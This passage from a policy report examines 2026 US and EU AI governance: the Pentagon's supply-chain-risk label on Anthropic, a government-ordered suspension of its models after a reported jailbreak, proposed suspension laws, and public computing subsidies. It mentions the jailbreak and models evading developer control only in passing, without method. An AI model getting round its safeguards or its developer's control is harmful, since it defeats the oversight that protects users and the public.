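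A slowdown could weaken the leaders' position or protect it. If only these four companies slowed down, smaller developers and Chinese laboratories could catch up. But Amodei also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". President Trump called the danger that AI could take over the world a "hoax", so the companies are unlikely to get much help from the White House.

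A law could slow AI development without a private agreement between competitors, and the plaintiffs say they would accept such a law. Its effect on competition would depend on which developers it covered. If it limited only the largest developers, their rivals could catch up. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop everyone from training a model using more than 10^25 operations, but the leading developers could keep selling the models they had already released.

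## Does oversight give governments too much power over AI?

Any rule that can keep a model off the market gives some official the power to decide which models reach the public. In the EU, the AI Act gives that power to the European Commission. Congress has passed no such law, yet in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

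### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. That September it insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

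On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop those two as well, and it refused. In early March he formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department.

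Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

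The appeals judges disagreed about what makes a supplier a risk. The law covers products that a supplier might "otherwise manipulate", and the majority took this to include ordinary control over how a product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could send out updates, and that Claude had refused some of the department's requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

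National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may also apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Leading AI developers all train their models to refuse some requests, so a defense secretary could find grounds to exclude any of them. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

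Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the label on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that many of the department's suppliers develop weapons (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). An army can reasonably avoid software that might not carry out an order in battle. But the court's opinion mentions only the two remaining prohibitions, which are much narrower than the ones Michael described. The department could also have stopped buying Claude without restricting what its contractors use. It also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so the restrictions can't have made the model useless to it.

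The label hasn't crippled Anthropic, which was valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. A small company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The administration began to consider reviewing all such models before release.

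In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary test lasting two or three weeks at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. They doubted that the president could lawfully force companies to take part. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry to meet defence needs, but they thought it was a poor fit because its power to collect information is meant for finding weak points in supply chains. They didn't discuss export-control law, which the government used a month later.

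On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified tests and the voluntary review before release. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had lobbied against that draft and called the shorter period "a game changer", because companies could comply without delaying a release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks also said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

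The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It also says that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue officials who kept its model for longer than 30 days.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that President Trump's order is a better foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's order because it sets up a government test of what a model can do. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, is more doubtful about the agencies that will run the tests. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff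 and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury, which shares responsibility for the tests, knows mainly about threats to banks.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had been out for three days. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

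The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Axios's account of an unnamed official, who said in the government's defence that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

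Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other publicly available models could do the same (ypyl, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

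On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and CAISI had reviewed the new safeguards, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Reuters, via CNA).

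### OpenAI's limited release and the secret framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to limit the launch before opening it to everyone as planned. OpenAI told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model more widely about two weeks later, after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

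In July, CNBC reported that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement about approving Fable 5.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says roughly 100 organisations have early access and calls the list of them potentially the most consequential part of the process. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before criminals have an equally good tool. The government has published no criteria for joining the list, so a small bank can't find out why a large one is on it.

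The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August and decided to keep it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October, so the public didn't know which models it covered. After the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, although it helped publish one of Kimi K3 in the summer.

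Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would show attackers what to aim for and would let developers train their models to pass it. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated which encryption keys and computer chips they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A similar public standard for AI would let a developer predict whether officials will want to review its next model.

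### Was the shutdown justified?

Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was a limited version of the same system, so anyone who got past its safeguards might gain some of the abilities Anthropic had withheld. The government says it asked for a pause before ordering one, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic improved the safeguards. The government also restricted GPT-5.6, though it had no comparable quarrel with that model's developer. This is evidence that it was not simply punishing Anthropic.

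The warning came from Amazon, and that also fits this reading. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had little reason to invent a problem, though it also develops its own models.

Transformer nevertheless calls the order arbitrary. Officials had no formal test result and no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous, and they used an export law to take a product away from Americans. The Brennan Center adds that the June order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in the testing process, and that this process didn't yet exist when the department acted. The dispute with the Pentagon makes the government's motives harder to judge, though allies of the administration deny that the two are connected.

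In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written two weeks after the shutdown, Ball called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, meaning that companies need permission in practice although no statute requires it. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission, so a developer that wanted to comply in advance would have had to guess.

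The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, though the think tank is close to the Democrats and Ball's is on the centre-right. Conner wrote both this article and the one on the unpublished framework, so they aren't independent. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that officials could, for instance, secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. They could also hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders might never find out if the process is secret.

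Officials probably had a genuine security concern, since they restricted OpenAI as well and ended the shutdown fairly quickly. But the process wouldn't have stopped them if they had wanted to punish a critic. They could choose the law, the evidence and the length of the suspension themselves, and they didn't have to explain their choices publicly.

The government's different treatment of the two companies is the best evidence of de facto licensing. OpenAI accepted a request and lost about two weeks of general sales, while Anthropic, if the official's account is right, refused one and lost all access to its best models. After that, any developer would hesitate to treat a government request as optional.

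Just Security had expected the leading developers to gain from the arrangement, but the evidence so far is mixed. Both companies complained in public, and OpenAI said that government control over access shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). But both also helped officials decide what the companies had to do, and a smaller developer might not get the same attention.

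### How much misuse the shutdown prevented

Nobody has published evidence that the shutdown stopped an attack. Fable and Mythos are nearly absent from Anthropic's misuse cases, but that may be unrelated to the 19 days offline.

The effect depends on whose account of the jailbreak is right. If other public models could find the same flaws, criminals could simply use those, and the shutdown prevented almost nothing. If Fable 5 offered something new, it delayed attackers by up to 19 days. On UK AISI's estimate, open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly 120 to 210 days, so the shutdown would have covered this share of the time before criminals could download a similar model:

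19 ÷ 210 ≈ 9%, to 19 ÷ 120 ≈ 16%

The value of that delay depends on what defenders repaired in the meantime. The June order gave federal agencies 30 days to prioritise cyber defence, a deadline that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts at 2 July. The government lifted the controls two days before that deadline and hasn't said what it had repaired by then. It could publish how many flaws agencies fixed between 12 June and 1 July without describing any of them, and that number would be a better measure of the delay's value than its length.

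The new classifier has probably done more to prevent misuse than the delay, because it is still in place. Developers often fix jailbreaks without a government order, so Anthropic might have built the classifier anyway after Amazon reported the problem, but the shutdown gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

The order also weakened security in some ways. Everyone lost access to the models, including the organisations that were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Customers learned that a government could suddenly cut off software they relied on. Some may keep a second supplier, which would make them more resilient. Others may choose open-weight Chinese models, which nobody can switch off but which have much weaker safeguards.

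Reviewing models before release also brings a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that the government creates a target for attackers when it collects details of models and cyber threats in federal systems. A spy who broke into those systems might learn about several companies' models at once.

### Who should be able to stop a model

Two proposals would set legal limits on the government's power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Politico revealed in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft in Congress. Congress has passed neither.

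| | Practice in June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates developers | Federal agencies | Private evaluators with a government licence | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can suspend a model | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Danger required | No published standard | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |

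Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the evaluators, and companies that defied a suspension could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. The bill would also give officials broad authority to write detailed rules.

Anthropic's draft bill covers only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

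Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He concedes there is a case for weakening the rule-making and shutdown powers, because a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse them. Anthropic's experience in June makes this worry understandable, but it also gives the company an interest in a law that would make it hard for the government to stop the company.

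Other critics, whose comments are collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, are harsher. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but the draft lists nothing to weigh against it. The requirement that the danger be imminent makes the department's case even harder. A 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion, but a judge might well decide that a 5% chance isn't imminent.

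Bullock also objects that the evaluators would not need a licence, so developers could choose the most lenient evaluator. Ball's private regulators would create the same risk. The FRONTIER Act's licences would help prevent this, but they would also let officials decide who may inspect the industry.

The draft would also override much of California's and New York's laws and stop states from suspending a model on their own. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, notes that the draft is weaker than some state rules, such as those on companies' internal use of models. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the best measures the company proposed. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

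The June shutdown shows how the two designs differ. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to declare an imminent catastrophic risk, and could perhaps have done so on the same evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to prove its case to a judge. Fable 5 would have stayed online if the jailbreak revealed only minor, known flaws, but if the government was right about the danger, the days in court would have given attackers time. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's cases needed less than two days to rob dozens of organisations.

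A short emergency power would deal with both problems. The secretary could suspend a model at once, but would have to publish a reason, and the suspension would end after a few days unless a judge extended it. The Center for American Progress suggests a similar temporary power to restrict models, with court review and a possible override by Congress. De Mooy would have a model released by default if any review ran out of time, so that officials couldn't block it just by failing to decide.

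A judge protects a company only if the judge is willing to question officials' claims about national security. Appeals from the trial court in Anthropic's draft would go to the same appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's label. That court also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, because it found that doing so wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. Congress would therefore have to specify what evidence the government must produce, as well as which court decides.

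### What governments do with AI themselves

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would regulate developers, and neither focuses on how governments use AI models. The EU's AI Act covers government use only in part, because Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, which helps explain the exclusion.

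The exemption depends on the purpose, so the same software can be legal for one agency and illegal for another. A police force that used AI to identify everyone in a crowd in real time would have to satisfy the Act's narrow exceptions, while an intelligence service could do it for national security without breaking the Act. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, but governments often keep such surveillance secret, which makes it hard to challenge. A government that wanted to watch its opponents would also have a strong reason to call them a security threat.

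The Act does cover a system that an army developed if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement. A developer that sells a general-purpose model commercially must still meet its duties for that model, even if one of its customers is an army. But those duties mostly concern what strangers might do with the model, and they give European officials no say in how a defence ministry uses it.

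American law has a similar gap. New York and Illinois exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the June order covers only hacking and computer security. In the Pentagon dispute, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Hegseth wanted to remove were terms in a company's contract.

The Pentagon's objection to this has some merit. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives, and it is strange for a private company to decide how a country may fight. But the contract mattered because Congress hadn't settled the question. If Congress passed a law on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the limits would come from elected lawmakers and bind every supplier. Contract terms protect the public only as long as every capable developer insists on them. OpenAI signed its own agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after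 the government acted against Anthropic.

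## Do subsidies and public computing steer AI toward beneficial uses?

Testing requirements, export controls and shutdown orders restrict what people may do with AI. Governments can instead pay for research that companies neglect, which might make misuse harder. They can also give computing power to people who can't afford it, which might leave fewer decisions to the companies with the largest data centres. So far, governments have spent far more on computing in general than on protection against misuse.

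### Why a subsidy might change what researchers work on

When a developer finds a better way to make models refuse dangerous requests, rivals can copy the method once they read about it, and most of the people it protects never bought the product. The developer pays the whole cost but earns only part of the benefit, so it does less of this research than would be best for society, and a subsidy can make up the shortfall.

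Economists have worked out the longer-term effects for energy, in a theory called directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use "clean" or "dirty" inputs, in which researchers improve whichever pays better. The more advanced technology often pays better because it already has more customers. If the dirty technology is ahead, a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can shift researchers to the clean one. Both policies can be temporary if buyers can easily replace one input with the other, because researchers will prefer the clean technology once it is ahead.

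A simplified example shows why timing matters. A dangerous technology is at level 100 and a safe one at level 50. The profit from improving each is proportional to its level, and all researchers work on the more profitable one, which then improves by 10% a year. Without help, everyone works on the dangerous technology. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from safe research moves them all across, and the safe technology catches up after:

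ln(100 ÷ 50) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 7.3 years

If the government waits five years, the dangerous technology reaches 161 while the safe one stays at 50. The subsidy must now more than triple the profit, and it must last:

ln(161 ÷ 50) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 12.3 years

The car industry provides some evidence that prices affect what companies invent. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues compared patents for combustion engines with patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. They also tended to keep inventing the kind of technology they had invented before. In *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review further research and find ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

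This supports AI subsidies less than it may seem to. Cheap public computing doesn't discourage any kind of AI the way expensive fuel discourages the use of combustion engines. Unless funders choose carefully among projects, it also lowers the cost of dangerous research. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best policy combines a tax with a subsidy. In AI, the closest equivalent to the tax is what developers of dangerous models spend to meet their legal duties.

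Defensive AI doesn't replace dangerous AI the way an electric car replaces a petrol one. A hospital that buys AI to repair its software doesn't make criminals less interested in using AI to attack it. Support for defensive AI may therefore have to last as long as the threat does.

### Paying for defences first

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, propose that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less harmful, as when a developer filters dangerous material out of a biology model's training data. Defensive technologies, such as DNA order screening, limit the damage. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less risk. For example, a hospital might use a model trained only on medicine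 instead of a general one that can also write hacking tools.

A small change in the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. A tool that repairs software flaws is worth much more if hospitals get it six months before criminals can use AI to find those flaws than six months after.

Funders can't easily tell in advance which research is defensive. A program that finds software flaws, for example, is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Funders can be more confident about things an attacker can hardly use, such as better air filters or faster installation of software updates. These protect people whichever model an attacker has, so they also fit the resilience approach that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

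### Public computers in Europe, the United States and Britain

The largest public programmes support computing for many purposes. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports that the EU budget pays half of EuroHPC's costs and the participating countries pay the rest. Research projects use the machines for free, and start-ups and medium-sized firms get special terms. The EU now has 19 "AI Factories", centres that help researchers and companies use this computing for AI. JUPITER, the network's most powerful machine, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second European machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position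 in global rankings* (2026).

The American programme is smaller. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with $30 million of federal money and $80 million in private contributions. At $5.60 per chip-hour, $110 million would rent about 2,200 H100s for a year. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that more than 25 companies and other private partners have taken part. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new operations centre, which will run the programme's website and help its users. Congress still hasn't given the programme permanent legal status.

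NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs. The money pays for coordination, training and teaching materials, while states, universities, charities and companies pool resources for the computers. Regions without a rich university or donor may struggle to get them.

California's CalCompute isn't ready to use. Under SB 53, the consortium's design is due by 1 January 2027, and the work depends on funding from the Legislature.

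Researchers can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that is part of Britain's AI Research Resource. Davies and Vipra describe how the government paused a separate supercomputer project, priced at around £900 million, but soon made new promises when researchers and companies objected. Such reversals make it hard for a university to plan a project that needs years of computing.

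### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". These are data centres rather than factories, and they will run imported chips. The official *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU set minimum sizes in H100-equivalents, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the EU's maximum contributions:

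| | Each medium site (up to four) | Each large site (up to three) | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Member states are to match the EU's €5 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. But only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on a long-term budget that the member states haven't agreed on. That €1 billion and an equal national contribution would make up about 7% of the €30 billion total.

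Governments will support AI gigafactories by promising to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than by paying for construction directly, so banks that lend to the builders know part of the income is safe. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's promise can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that member states must at least match it. Governments can also help without paying. Portugal, for example, has guaranteed its national bid a large grid connection, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

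The project is late. The Commission expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025, but bids are now due on 30 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium sites. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in November that member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, and that she hoped projects could start within a year (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). Operators have up to 18 months from signing to open their sites, so some might not open until 2029.

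The Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, but interest may have weakened since. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* summarises interviews in which would-be bidders doubted that enough companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Experts also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them, because they put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. The comments are anonymous and come from people who would benefit from better terms, but the repeated delays suggest that the financing is difficult.

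### How far this is from the frontier

The public machines are small beside those of a single leading developer. Epoch AI's figures put xAI at roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | about 5,400 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| One large gigafactory, minimum size | 100,000 |
| All seven gigafactories, minimum sizes | 600,000 |
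| xAI at the end of 2025 | about 660,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

xAI therefore had about 27 times as much computing power as JUPITER. If all seven gigafactories open at their minimum sizes, they will together have slightly less than one American company had years earlier. Nvidia makes that much computing power in under ten days.

They could still train a large model. Running at 30% of its top speed, a gigafactory of 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 39 days. If governments bought 34% of its time and used all of it for one project, the same run would take:

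39 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 115 days

A group of European universities could train a model with nearly five times as much compute as GPT-4, but only if it persuaded every other public user to wait. That would still be less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok-3, released in early 2025.

American officials don't aim that high. Ellen Zegura of NSF said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and wanted researchers to have broad access to the next level down, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. Zegura thinks new ideas can start there as long as researchers stay "in shooting distance" of the top. That seems right for much safety research. With a few dozen chips and an open-weight model, a university can study how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. But it needs access from a developer to study abilities that appear only in the largest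 closed models, however many public chips are available.

### Money for safety research

Governments also fund safety research directly, but on a much smaller scale. UK AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million (about $20 million) from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. That is less than 4% of the estimated $520 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million, and some funded projects also get computing time.

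The fund can support more research than a comparison with the cost of a training run suggests, because many alignment researchers mainly need salaries and a modest number of chips. Companies have little reason to pay for findings that help their rivals, so a few million pounds may support research that nobody else would have funded.

Alignment research aims to make models do what their developers intend. It could make a coup harder by helping auditors find the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. It offers less protection against a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Governments would have to fund other defences against such criminals, such as software repair and DNA screening. Other agencies usually pay for these, so it is hard to add up what any government spends on protection against AI misuse.

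### What the money has bought

NSF says the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 projects and thousands of researchers and students. These figures don't show how many projects concerned safety, what they discovered, or whether their leaders would have found the computing elsewhere. No public programme described here appears to have published an independent evaluation that answers these questions, or reported what share of its computing went to safety or defence.

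Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries and found that academics remain the main users of public computing programmes. They warn that these programmes may keep serving researchers who already know how to apply. Many applicants need only a small cluster of chips and help setting up the software. Spending on small clusters and technical staff may therefore help more people than spending the same money on one large machine.

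Funders could collect better evidence cheaply by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time from popular programmes with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar. They could follow both groups for a few years and count how many in each published safety tools, started companies or left for a large developer. If the two groups did equally well, the computing time probably made little difference.

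The aims of most programmes also make them unlikely to steer AI towards defence by themselves. The official summary of the gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), mentions competitiveness, sovereignty, industry and small firms, but not protection against misuse. The full specifications call for "secure and trustworthy AI", but their detailed conditions mostly concern who controls the site and its data. For instance, a European-controlled company must lead each project, and operators must keep data out of reach of foreign courts. These rules would protect a European hospital's records from an American subpoena, but they would not affect which models people build.

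Open Future also objects that the gigafactories steer AI towards methods that need enormous data centres. If early support compounds, as the theory predicts, Europe could get locked into those methods even if there are better ones that need less computing. Britain had a smaller version of this problem with ARCHER2, a supercomputer built entirely from conventional processors. It turned out to be poorly suited to AI.

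### Subsidies for winning a race

Some subsidies aren't meant to steer AI. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion for building and expanding chip factories in the United States, about 350 times the NAIRR pilot's initial funding. Lawmakers wanted the country to depend less on Taiwan for chips and to stay ahead of China. TSMC alone was awarded up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona.

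Whoever buys a chip decides what to do with it. If the grants increase the world's supply, computing gets cheaper both for someone screening DNA orders and for someone training a model to hack. The grants could then bring dangerous capabilities sooner, though not if TSMC would have built the same factories without them. They also have a security benefit that doesn't depend on speeding up AI, because a war over Taiwan would cut off the chips that defenders need.

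The CHIPS Act sets conditions on its subsidies, but they concern rivalry between countries. Companies that accept them may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. This helps the United States keep its lead, which reduces what a hostile state can do and adds to American power. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, funded largely by grants it had promised but not yet paid. It now owns part of a company whose exports it controls, and may be tempted to favour it over others.

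A shared facility can spread the benefits. Imec, a Belgian research centre, opened a €2.5 billion line in February 2026 on which companies and researchers can test new chip designs before paying for mass production. Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, praises the line and wants it to stay open to start-ups and universities, so that a few established firms can't take it over. But the line doesn't favour safe uses of AI over dangerous ones.

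### Whether public computing spreads power

Supporters of public computing say that without it, ambitious researchers leave for the large companies, and fewer independent experts remain to check those companies. Davies and Vipra take this argument seriously but warn that much of the money goes to the companies that already dominate. Governments buy Nvidia's chips, or give researchers vouchers for Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. Some Chinese cities pay 40–50% of a start-up's computing bill with vouchers. NAIRR's private partners supply their own products, so students may learn to rely on those products.

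Buying chips gives a university more control over its computing than a cloud voucher does. If it buys Nvidia chips, it adds to Nvidia's revenue but can decide what to run on them for years. If it relies on vouchers, it needs a new one every year, and the cloud company can change its prices or terms. The sums are too small to strengthen Nvidia much or to weaken it, since even all seven gigafactories at their minimum sizes would need less than 3% of its 2026 production.

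The gigafactories raise a more serious version of the objection. The tender lets "hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies, act as main customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Suppose public bodies buy 34% of the time on a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and an American cloud company rents the rest:

public users: 34,000 H100-equivalents

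cloud company: 66,000 H100-equivalents

The public guarantee would then have helped to finance almost twice as much computing for an established cloud giant as for everyone it was supposed to help. This is an extreme case. The cloud company would rent the computing rather than own it, and bidders that rely on a few large customers must have a plan with deadlines for finding others. But if European demand is as weak as some bidders fear, the operator may need to keep the cloud company as a customer. A set limit on any one customer's share, lowered each year, would be easier to enforce than a plan.

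Davies and Vipra suggest other protections. Independent boards with members from universities, charities and small firms could use public criteria to decide who gets computing time. Buyers could prefer equipment that works with several suppliers' products. Davies and Vipra also want competition authorities to act, for example by requiring Nvidia to give rivals fair access to CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use with its chips. They don't expect public computing to change the market without such measures.

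They also suggest that people who use public computers could be required to publish their findings and share the models they train, which would spread power at some risk of misuse. This condition would stop a company from using public money to build a private product, and it is sensible for most models. But sharing a model that can design pathogens or break into networks would give criminals the same capability. A public computing centre could require tests for those capabilities before publication, and let outside researchers study a dangerous model on the centre's machines without downloading the weights.
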